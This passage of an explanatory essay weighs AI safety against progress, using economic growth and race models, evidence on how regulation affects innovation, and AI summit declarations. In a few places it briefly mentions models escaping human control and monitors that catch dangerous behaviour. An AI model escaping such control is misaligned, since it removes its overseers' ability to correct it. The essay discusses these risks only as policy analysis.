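where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps. More advanced technology is always more dangerous if x stays the same. But the planner keeps everything at first and later gives up more and more for safety, because a rich society barely misses the consumption and has more to lose. The hazard rate rises and then falls, which they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists have drawn for pollution.

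Long-term survival is possible in this model only if γ (gamma) is greater than 1. This number measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, doubling a person's income is worth the same whether they are rich or poor, and when it is higher, the doubling is worth less to a rich person. In a simulation with γ at 1.5 and a present hazard rate of 0.1% a year, civilisation has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. It also increases danger in the short term, so people living at the time could easily mistake this small gain for a loss.

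According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model made consumption the source of existential risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version meets this objection because its hazard rate rises directly with technology. But the model still relies on the planner choosing well. If governments persistently spend too little on safety, risk may fall too late or not at all, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this could reverse their result.

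A second limitation, more serious for AI, is that the case for speed applies only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which danger grows with technology, as (1 + t)^k, while protective policies reduce it by a factor of (1 + t)^−2, which depends only on how much time has passed. Total risk is 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1, and infinite otherwise. The chance of survival is about 14% at k = 0.5, under 1% at k = 0.8, and zero at k = 1, so faster progress (a higher k) is worse here. Laws, inspectors and international agreements may well improve with time rather than with technology, and AI may speed up capability research more than safety research. An argument for general economic growth therefore doesn't carry over to speeding up frontier AI alone.

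Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) revised the paper in December 2025 and now ask which growth rate minimises risk. They find that if some risky technology already exists, this rate is typically above zero and could easily be high. A society growing more slowly than this can lower its total risk by speeding up, but growth beyond this rate raises the risk. Asking which rate minimises risk is better than asking whether safety and progress are complements, because they can be complements at one speed and not at another.

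### How much risk is growth worth?

A society might also accept some extra risk because it wants what the technology offers. The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, studies when it should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In a simple version of the problem, a planner runs AI for T years, during which consumption grows at a rate g and the chance of extinction is δ a year. The planner then stops, and the risk ends. The aim is to maximise

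e^(−δT) × u(C)

where C is consumption at the end and u is how much a person values living at that level. The planner should stop when the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption, reaches g/δ. After that point, another year of growth is worth less than the lives it puts at risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that a year of life was worth about five years of consumption in the United States in 2019. If AI raises growth (g) to 10% a year and brings a 1% annual risk of extinction (δ), then g/δ is 10 and the best stopping time depends on γ.

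| γ | Years of AI progress | Final consumption | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 148 times today's | 61% |
| 1.5 | 10.8 | 2.9 times today's | 90% |
| 2 | 6.1 | 1.8 times today's | 94% |

A planner with γ at 1 would accept a 39% chance of extinction to make the survivors enormously rich. With γ at 2, the planner would accept only 6%. If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5 and none of these planners would start. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise find that people with γ above 1 should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much growth AI brings.

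The result depends on AI's benefits coming as consumption. Longer lives would change it, because richer people don't necessarily value an extra year of life any less. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years from 40 to 80, a person who cared only about expected years would be indifferent between accepting and rejecting AI with a 50% risk of immediate death, whatever the value of γ. This calculation leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and have no say in whether to take the risk.

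Jones also assumes that stopping is perfectly safe, an assumption that Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject. If a society that stops still faces background risk, stopping becomes less attractive. Small changes to the calculation can also affect the result. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, a post for readers in the effective altruism movement, corrected its code in August 2025 because the program had found a decision that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected code recommends a pause in some cases.

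### What people can learn by waiting

Waiting has another benefit if it reveals how harmful a technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which many sectors can adopt a new technology while society learns about its dangers. In the model, the best policy is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a paradox.

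A two-year example shows why. Suppose the technology yields a benefit of 1 this year and G next year. There is a probability p that it is harmful, and society will find out at the end of this year. If society has already adopted a harmful technology by then, it cannot undo the decision, and next year it suffers damage of d × G. If it waits, it gives up this year's benefit but can adopt the technology next year if it proves safe. Adopting now is better only if

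1 > p × d × G

With invented values of p = 10% and d = 6, the right-hand side is 0.9 if G is 1.5, so society should adopt now. If G is 2, it is 1.2, so society should wait. The more the technology is about to improve, the smaller this year's benefit is relative to the damage that hasty adoption could lock in.

The result would disappear if society could easily withdraw a harmful technology, or if it learned nothing by waiting. A company might be able to withdraw a faulty chatbot in an afternoon, but nobody can recall a model once it has been released for anyone to download. Without regulation, firms will also adopt a technology too fast if other people bear some of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally isn't enough, presumably because mistakes do far more damage in some sectors than in others.

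People may also use the time to make the technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, adds safety research directly to the hazard rate:

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk of operating the current model, k is the risk of each step to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard of every later model. A laboratory that slows down without learning anything spends more months exposed to h and still takes the same steps, so its total risk goes up. Slowing down lowers total risk only if the extra months add enough to S to outweigh the added exposure to h.

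Gan works through a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance to 40%, but this isn't evidence for pausing, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce the 40% figure.

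His more useful result concerns a regulator that promises both to keep the hazard below about 4.9% a month and to delay no milestone by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so safety researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the assumed productivity, this would take at least 17.2 months, even if the laboratory used all its computing power for safety. The two promises allow 30 months in total, so no policy can keep both if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

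Gan also constructs a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs one eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. At 69% of the assumed productivity, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. The laboratory provides no AI services to customers for 30 months, which would be hard to sustain commercially.

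Gan's laboratory obeys the regulator, and its rivals appear only as a deadline. The hardest objection to waiting, though, is that somebody else won't.

### What rivalry does to caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

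Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But if it was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, it has added to the chance of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

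If this is more than 1, they choose complete safety. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. It rises with μ, because natural differences in capability are then larger and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

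| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In this setting, risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Adding teams raises the risk, with one exception. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, more teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

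A laboratory that expects to lose can't usually be certain of it, yet in this model the highest score wins every time. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that assumption for a race between two states. State 1's chance of winning is

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If state 1 leads by 0.2, its chance of winning is 55% when m is 1 and 88% when m is 10. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

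Risk generally rises with decisiveness, since a state has little reason to skimp on safety if skimping barely improves its chances. The effect of information also depends on m. States that know each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they are close. In a simulation with fairly high enmity, sharing this information is more dangerous than keeping it private when m is above about 6, and safer when m is lower. Openness about capabilities should therefore help most when nobody yet knows which line of research will work, and become more dangerous near the end of the race, when each side can see exactly what another month of effort would achieve.

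Emery-Xu and colleagues support their model with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the United States, wrongly believing that it was far behind, built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. But the public launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, sped up a race by showing the two rivals that they were close, and the United States hurried a satellite programme that it had been content to leave behind schedule. There is only one case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, so the cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the American atomic bomb project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose the war, so rivalry can't have been the only cause of that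 risk-taking.

In a real AI race, the losers also run dangerous experiments. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both states choose less safety when the loser's safety also affects the chance of disaster, because each state's precautions slow only itself while the other state gets part of the benefit. This weakens the case for any plan to make AI safe by keeping one careful developer in front.

States can sometimes stop racing before one of them wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that a state that is behind will hold back from a risky technology until it catches up, if that state is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader can sometimes get a rival to give up the dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries in return. This bargain can hold without an enforcer if both sides do better by keeping it,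 but when the prize for being first is large, it works only when the gap between them falls within certain ranges.

### When safer methods make racers less careful

Safety research can lead racers to take more risks because they are better protected, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster. This is called risk compensation. Neither race model varies how well precautions work, but a small change to Armstrong and colleagues' first case shows when risk compensation would occur.

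Suppose researchers publish a free method that multiplies the remaining danger of any AI by r. A team that takes precautions z now has a chance of disaster of r × (1 − z). Cutting precautions still gains as much speed as before but adds less danger, so the teams go on cutting until

s × e/μ = r/n, so s = r × μ/(e × n)

or until they have no precautions left to cut. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1.2, again invented numbers, the results are as follows.

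| Danger left by the method (r) | Precautions each team takes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no new method) | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 52% |
| 0.625 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 20% |

A method that removes a fifth of the danger raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 52%, because the teams respond by cutting their own precautions. The method lowers the chance of disaster only if it removes more than 60% of the danger. By that point the teams have abandoned all their own precautions, so they can't offset further gains by cutting more.

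Safety research can backfire in a race when it protects careless developers, because that invites carelessness, but research that rewards careful developers doesn't have this effect. Suppose that a different method makes each unit of precaution 25% more effective and does nothing for a team that takes none. The teams then keep their precautions at 0.6, safety rises to 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. A tool that gets more information out of a week of testing is closer to this kind of research, while a monitor that catches dangerous behaviour after a rushed release is closer to the kind that protects careless developers.

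A rule can also prevent the offset. If a regulator required both teams to keep their precautions at 0.6, the first method with r at 0.8 would lower the chance of disaster to 32%. Safety research and safety rules are then complements in the strict sense, since the method does harm without the rule. But the regulator has to be able to see the precautions, and an international race may have no regulator.

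### The doomed rock climber

A more radical argument is that safety measures can be harmful even if nobody responds to them by taking more risks. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall before she reaches the top. Chalk would improve her grip, so she would climb higher and fall further. Anyone who cared about her would refuse to give her any. They then apply the same reasoning to an AI system that is growing more powerful:

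1. The system is certain to suffer a safety failure.
2. The more powerful it is when it fails, the worse the failure will be.
3. A safety measure would delay the first failure until the system is more powerful.
4. Installing the measure therefore has a lower expected value than not installing it.

The first premise is stronger than the argument needs, so it is easy to deny, but much of the argument holds without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early failure would do 10 units of harm and a late one 100. A safety measure would prevent an early failure that is otherwise certain, leaving only a probability p of the late one. The measure is worth installing only if p is below 10%. Someone who thinks that AI will probably, but not certainly, fail therefore still has to worry that preventing an early failure could lead to a worse one later. However, the race models and Gan's equation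 both give reasons to think that p is not fixed, since it falls if developers have time and motives to be careful.

Even if failure is certain, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because they leave out what the system does before it fails. If the extra years of working AI were worth more than 90 in these units, the measure would be worth having despite the worse failure. A climber gains nothing comparable by climbing higher, but the benefits of those years of AI might include cured diseases, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models they would include getting through a dangerous period sooner.

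The second premise, that failures do more harm as systems become more powerful, is plausible up to a point. A misbehaving chatbot does less harm than a misbehaving system that runs a power grid. But the premise may not hold if defences improve faster than the system's power, and it does not hold if a failure at either the lower or the higher level of power would kill everyone. In that case the later failure is no worse, and the safety measure has delayed it.

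The third premise is the weakest, because it is true only of some safety measures. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful, so people rely on it for more. Cutting a system off from outside networks instead limits the harm it can do if it fails, and refusing to build a stronger model until the present one passes certain tests holds back capability. The argument gives no reason to oppose the last two measures.

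The argument also depends on an early failure ending the climb. A climber who slips at four feet goes home, but AI developers who have a small accident have usually fixed the immediate fault and carried on. If they carry on, refusing the safety measure leads to both the early failure and the later one. The argument is strongest against a measure that hides small failures without preventing large ones, if people would have stopped after seeing the small ones.

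## Do safety rules slow innovation and adoption?

Some safety rules slow innovation, especially in small firms, while others help new technologies spread. Most of the evidence comes from laws on privacy, pollution, employment and product standards. Very little concerns limits on training frontier models, where the pace of progress matters most for catastrophic risk.

"Innovation" can refer to several stages. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes three: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and adoption, when people and organisations start using those products. A few laboratories do most of the inventing at the frontier. Adoption happens in hospitals, banks and offices, and usually takes much longer.

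A rule can slow invention and still increase adoption. In a hypothetical example, developers offer 100 diagnostic tools, and a typical hospital trusts 20 of them enough to use. A new testing rule makes 20 tools too expensive to develop, but hospitals now trust 30% of the remaining 80, so each uses 24. If they trusted only 25%, each would still use 20, and the rule would have reduced the number of tools without increasing adoption. The dispute over safety rules is largely about how much they reduce invention and how much they increase trust.

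### Is regulation why Europe lags behind?

European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, compared with 73% for American companies. Bradford (2024) argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* that European regulation is not the main cause of this gap, although many politicians and technology executives blame it.

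One of her reasons is that the European Union (EU) did little to regulate the digital economy before 2010, years after Google (1998) and Facebook (2004) were founded. Its rules on platforms' liability for what users post were also similar to American ones. Europe therefore failed to produce a company like Google even when its rules were fairly permissive. Since then, EU regulators have mainly pursued large American companies, and few people think those companies have stopped innovating.

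The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whose earlier work Bradford criticises, replied in a 2025 review for Jotwell that her arguments against blaming regulation can be countered. His earlier work offers an answer to the point about timing. The EU already had a data protection directive in 1995, and he had suggested that Facebook, Gmail and Amazon might not exist if the whole world had strictly followed it. The success of the American giants is also weak evidence for Bradford's case, because they can afford lawyers. A better test would be how small European firms fared, and Bradford accepts that privacy law has imposed real costs on them.

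Bradford offers four other explanations for Europe's lag. The first is that Europe has no single digital market. A start-up there faces 24 official languages and many differences in national law. In 2015, only 4% of the digital services consumed in the EU were sold across a border. In a 2019 survey, over 60% of European businesses called value-added tax procedures a significant or very significant obstacle to trading across the EU.

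This explanation is also partly about regulation, but Bradford blames the complexity of the rules more than their strictness. She argues that without EU-wide laws Europe would have 27 different national ones, which would be worse for business. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, made the same argument for its AI law. The argument holds if national governments would otherwise have passed their own rules, but it doesn't show that a common rule is better for innovation than no rule.

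Another explanation is finance. European start-ups have relied more on banks, which avoid risky loans, and less on venture capital, which funds many young companies in the hope that a few will become very valuable. Between 1991 and 2000, institutional investors such as pension funds supplied 56% to 76% of American venture capital but 13% to 34% of Europe's. European companies can often raise a first round of funding, but they fall further behind American ones in later rounds. The American government has also funded a lot of early research, including work on the network that preceded the internet.

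Bradford also blames harsh bankruptcy laws, which make it costly for founders to fail. A comparison of the United States with ten European jurisdictions found that harsher personal insolvency laws discouraged people from starting risky businesses, but a study of a Finnish bankruptcy reform found no such relationship. Culture may also matter, since half of Europeans in one survey saw insolvency as the greatest risk of starting a business, compared with 30% of Americans.

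The last explanation is immigration. According to a 2018 study, 55% of American start-ups worth at least a billion dollars had an immigrant founder, although immigrants made up about 14% of the population. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a company with three founders counts even if only one is an immigrant. But another study, which avoids this problem, found that immigrants were 80% more likely than people born in the United States to found a firm.

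These explanations make it implausible that regulation alone caused Europe's lag, but they don't show how much it contributed. Bradford acknowledges that the relative importance of her four causes is hard to measure. The other causes may also be partly the result of regulation. If a privacy law makes investors less willing to fund European start-ups, it contributes to the shortage of finance, and treating that shortage as a separate cause would understate the effect of regulation.

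According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, Bradford advises the EU to keep its protections for users and reform its investment and immigration policies. She thinks the United States could adopt stronger protections without losing its advantages in capital and talent. This seems reasonable for privacy law, whose costs are probably modest compared with those advantages. The costs of other rules still have to be measured.

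### Studies that find costs

One of the clearest measurements of how regulation affects innovation comes from French labour law. Many French employment rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, so a firm with 49 has a reason not to grow. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021), the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen used this threshold to look for an effect on patents, their measure of innovation.

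Aghion and colleagues found a sharp fall in the share of innovating firms just below the threshold. When demand for their products rose, firms just below the threshold also increased their innovation less than others did, probably because an invention that sells well may force a firm to hire more people and take on the extra duties. Using an economic model fitted to the data, they estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%.

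The comparison just below the threshold is persuasive because firms near it are otherwise similar. The national figure is less certain because it depends on the study's model. For AI, the study is most relevant to rules that begin at a certain company size or amount of training computation, because a developer may stay just below the threshold. It is less relevant to a laboratory whose models are already far above it.

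The best-studied digital rule is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has limited how organisations collect and use personal data since May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and found that the number of new apps fell by half.

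Bradford objects that more apps do not always mean more innovation, because some copy others. This is a fair criticism of the count, but nobody can reliably predict which new apps will succeed, so if half as many people try to make one, some of the missing apps would probably have been popular. Janssen and colleagues estimate, using an economic model, that the law will eventually reduce users' benefit from apps by about a third, not counting any value users place on privacy.

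Small firms bear more of the burden because many compliance costs hardly depend on a firm's size. The Fortune 500, the largest American companies, spent about $7.8 billion preparing for the GDPR by May 2018, or roughly $16 million each. Google can absorb that sum, but it could exceed a start-up's entire budget. Johnson and colleagues found in a 2023 study that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after the law took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became more concentrated.

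A survey of small AI start-ups found that the GDPR could hurt young companies, which often have few customers and need data from elsewhere. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that European technology ventures attracted less investment relative to American ones after the GDPR. Comparing the two helps separate the law's effect from worldwide changes in investment. But the study covers only the short run, and many American companies also had to comply with the law to serve European customers.

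In his Jotwell review, Zarsky describes the research on the GDPR as inconclusive. The law applied across the EU at once, so researchers have no similar European firms outside its reach to use as a comparison. Some studies find less innovation in cutting-edge projects and more in work related to compliance. Zarsky still expects European privacy law to have a significant effect on AI development, because restrictions on data limit what developers can train on.

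Rules also differ in the kind of innovation they discourage. The GDPR seems to have shifted European firms from radical innovations towards small improvements, whereas the French labour rules discouraged small improvements more than radical ones. A single figure for the effect of regulation on innovation would therefore mean little.

Most of these studies also measure only part of the rules' effect. Bradford distinguishes market innovation, which companies can sell, from social innovation, such as a cleaner way of making products. A privacy law could reduce the first and increase the second. Her example of a change that achieved both kinds is Apple's 2021 iPhone update, which asked users whether apps could track them. Users gained privacy, and Apple's advertising revenue rose while Meta expected to lose billions of dollars a year. But part of Apple's gain probably came at the expense of its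 rivals, so the example shows that protecting users can be profitable for one company, not that it increases innovation overall.

### What makes a rule more or less costly

A rule's design may matter as much as whether there is a rule. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), a report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, reviews the evidence. The Centre is a research organisation whose members include regulators as well as Amazon and Microsoft. Both companies were among the members that gave the project support or input, though the report states that its authors worked independently.

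They start from the Porter hypothesis, the economist Michael Porter's 1991 argument that strict environmental rules can push firms to find better ways of working. There is reasonable evidence that such rules change the direction of innovation and lead to some inventions that firms would not otherwise have made. The claim that they make firms more productive overall is more controversial. Meyers and de Streel found very little research on whether any of this applies to digital rules, and they suspect that digital rules are more likely to do harm because digital technology changes faster and less predictably.

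A rule seems most likely to help innovation if it corrects a specific market failure, a problem that firms have no incentive or ability to solve by themselves. In the 1990s, for example, European law required mobile networks to use a common standard. Nokia and Ericsson could then sell the same equipment across Europe, while American companies promoted competing standards. A common test for AI models might similarly save each customer from devising its own. But regulators who choose a standard too early may lock in a poor one.

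Firms also need a realistic way to comply. Carbon prices encouraged innovation because companies could switch to renewable energy or use less energy. Without those options, the price would have been little more than a tax. This condition is hard to meet for some AI risks. If a law required developers to prove that a highly capable model could never escape human control, and nobody knew how to prove it, developers could comply only by not building the model. The law might still be justified, but its supporters could not honestly promise that it would not harm innovation.

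How a safety rule affects innovation depends on how strict it is. Weak rules can impose paperwork without changing what firms do, so making them stricter may encourage innovation. Beyond some point, compliance costs outweigh the gains or firms leave the market. Regulators can measure pollution and adjust the rules, but they often lack a comparable measure for AI, so they may not know whether they have passed that point.

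Meyers and de Streel generally prefer rules that set a goal and let firms choose how to meet it. A regulator could, for instance, require a model to resist attempts to extract instructions for a biological weapon without specifying which safeguard to use. But this flexibility can leave a firm unsure whether its method will satisfy the regulator. Official guidance can help, but firms may treat it as compulsory if departing from it is risky.

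The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows how safety rules could discourage new approaches to safety. The code is voluntary, but the Commission says that companies that sign it will enjoy more trust, while others can expect more requests for information and for access to test their models. It is understandable to inspect unfamiliar methods more closely, but doing so gives companies a reason to follow the code even when another method might be safer.

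### Why the EU postponed part of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or assessing loan applicants. These duties include managing risks, keeping records and providing human oversight. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products already covered by safety rules, such as lifts.

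The EU postponed its deadlines for high-risk AI shortly before the first one. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July. It delayed the main high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

The official reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act describes in general terms what high-risk systems must achieve, and standards bodies, in which industry plays a large part, are supposed to turn this into detailed specifications. Without them, a company would have had to guess how to show that its system was accurate or secure enough. Meyers and de Streel also link the Commission's simplification package to a wider political worry that EU rules had become too complex and costly.

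The postponement provides little evidence that safety rules hold back innovation, because the high-risk duties had not yet applied and nobody could have measured their effect. It does support the narrower criticism that the EU set a deadline before companies had a practical way to meet it. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which are closer to rules on frontier AI, had already begun to apply in August 2025.

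Meyers and de Streel warn that delay could also encourage companies that help write the standards to work slowly next time, in the hope of postponing another law. They point to Europe's planned ban on new combustion-engine cars, where a long transition gave manufacturers time to lobby against the rule. A regulator could reduce this problem by preparing temporary standards of its own, to apply if the industry's are late.

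### The case that safety enables adoption

Wiaterek and colleagues claim that safety wins developing countries the trust of users and investors, and they cite a payment service, a nuclear plant and a cyberattack as evidence. None of these examples involved AI, so they support the claim only if the same causes would operate with AI.

Wiaterek and colleagues cite M-PESA, which lets people in Kenya send money by mobile phone, as an example of trust leading to widespread use. They attribute its success to institutional backing and strong security. This is plausible, since few people would put their savings into a service that might lose them. But M-PESA was also useful to people without bank accounts, and it belonged to Kenya's largest mobile network, so we can't tell from its success alone how much was due to security.

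The history of mobile money regulation is mixed evidence for strict rules. Kenya's central bank allowed M-PESA to start in 2007 without a detailed law on mobile money, on the basis that a bank would hold customers' funds in trust. This simple safeguard dealt with the most obvious danger, and detailed rules came later. Similar safeguards could help a hospital or bank that introduces an AI system, but they would be much less useful for a frontier model whose most serious dangers may be unknown at release.

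The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost over $2 billion and never produced electricity. Wiaterek and colleagues attribute this failure to neglect of local risks, including environmental hazards and limited engineering capacity. The plant shows how expensive it can be to confront safety concerns after construction. Choosing another site early on, or deciding not to build at all, would have saved most of the money.

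But political distrust may have mattered as much as engineering in the decision to abandon the Bataan plant. Similar reactors have operated for decades in Slovenia and South Korea. The Philippine government abandoned Bataan in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster and the fall of President Ferdinand Marcos, whose government had ordered it. For AI, the example supports checking a major public system before paying for it. A frontier developer is in a different position, because it can sell a model around the world even if one government rejects it.

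In 2022, a ransomware attack, in which criminals block access to computer systems and demand payment, hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies. Wiaterek and colleagues put the cost at about 2.4% of the country's annual economic output. If that estimate is roughly right, better security would have been worth a great deal. But the attack isn't evidence that security makes people adopt new technology faster.

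Another of their figures is clearly wrong. They say that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of their economic output in 2021, or $4.12 billion. That would put the whole continent's output at about $41 billion, less than half of Kenya's. Either the percentage or the dollar amount must be badly wrong, so neither is a good basis for deciding how much to spend on security.

Wiaterek and colleagues also say that public trust in AI is already high in many of the countries they discuss. This weakens their argument, because safety rules can do less to increase adoption where people already trust the technology. The rules could still prevent a later loss of trust after a serious accident. To test whether safety rules increase adoption, researchers would need to compare similar places or products with different rules and see which had more users several years later.

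Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes fields such as medicine, because mistakes can have serious consequences and modern models are hard to understand. Many systems that predict people's behaviour for courts or insurers still use decades-old statistical methods. On this account, making AI more reliable is part of making it useful, and a more capable model may spread slowly until it is also more reliable.

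One of their examples is a tool from the American software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that it missed about two thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. This supports their view that a model can seem to work in development but fail in hospitals. Yet hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the tool. Poor safety doesn't limit adoption if buyers can't see it, which is a good reason to require independent testing before sale.

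The trust argument works best when the person who decides whether to use a system also bears the harm if it fails. A hospital that buys a bad diagnostic tool puts its own patients and reputation at risk. A criminal who uses a powerful model to attack a hospital doesn't bear the harm, so he has no reason to avoid the model, and it may still work well for the developer's other customers. Consumer trust therefore gives developers some reason to prevent errors, but a much weaker one to prevent misuse against other people or a loss of control that harms everyone.

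### Rules for frontier training

The available evidence is most useful for rules about data, product testing and the use of AI in particular industries. It gives governments good reason to avoid imposing fixed costs that only large companies can afford, and to ensure that firms have a way to comply. It also suggests that independent tests could help hospitals and other cautious buyers. None of the studies measures the effect of capping the computing power used to train a model, or of requiring a licence before training begins.

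The closest precedent may be drug approval. In 1962 the United States began to require companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had more than halved. New drugs also became rarer in Britain over the same period, so the law was probably not the only cause. Even so, requiring approval for frontier models could significantly affect their development.

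Drugs are easier to approve than frontier models because a company can test a drug on a limited number of patients and compare them with patients who didn't take it. Developers have no equally accepted test for whether a future model would escape human control, and a limit on training applies before there is a finished model to test. So regulators might block a safe model or approve a dangerous one, and the history of drug approval can't show how often they would do either.

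The usual worry about small firms matters less with limits on training frontier models, because only a few companies can afford to train one. A more direct drawback is that those companies would lose capability they would otherwise have developed. The alignment tax is a similar problem for a single model, but a training limit could hold back a whole generation of models. Whether a limit is worth this loss depends on how much risk it prevents, which can't be estimated from studies of apps or patents.

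A limit on frontier training would not necessarily slow adoption at first. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that high-stakes fields take years to adopt existing methods, a hospital would still have plenty to do with today's models during a one-year pause. Software companies can switch to a better model within days, so the pause would affect them much sooner.

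## How have governments described the relation in international talks?

Governments have endorsed both safety and progress in nearly all the international declarations on AI they have signed since 2023. None of these declarations limits the training of frontier models. Governments disagree about which aim depends on the other, who should decide when the two conflict, and whether any international body should have a say.

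### Five summit texts

| Summit | How signatories related safety and progress | Who endorsed the text | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI must be safe if people are to enjoy its benefits | 28 countries and the EU | No government that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Safety, innovation and inclusivity go together | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Safety is one aim among many, including access and sustainability | About 60 countries | United States, Britain |
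| G7, Canada, June 2025 | Adopting trustworthy AI brings prosperity | The seven leaders | No member |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Secure AI builds trust and so spreads the benefits | 88 countries and organisations | More than 100 UN members |

At Bletchley Park, governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also favoured regulation that was "pro-innovation and proportionate". The word "proportionate" implies that safety rules can have drawbacks to weigh against their benefits. The signatories left each country to decide which drawbacks to accept, which helps to explain how China and the United States could both sign.

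In Seoul, a smaller group of leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". Ministers from a larger group agreed to work on identifying the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Sixteen companies went further in separate voluntary commitments, promising to set such thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. This is the clearest answer in the series to what should give way when safety and progress conflict, but it came from companies rather than governments, and each company chooses its own thresholds.

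The Paris statement listed safety as one of many goals. Signatories wanted AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, and they also wanted to narrow digital divides, protect workers and limit AI's energy use. The two governments that refused to sign, Britain and the United States, had different objections. Britain said that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security, while the United States was more concerned about too much regulation.

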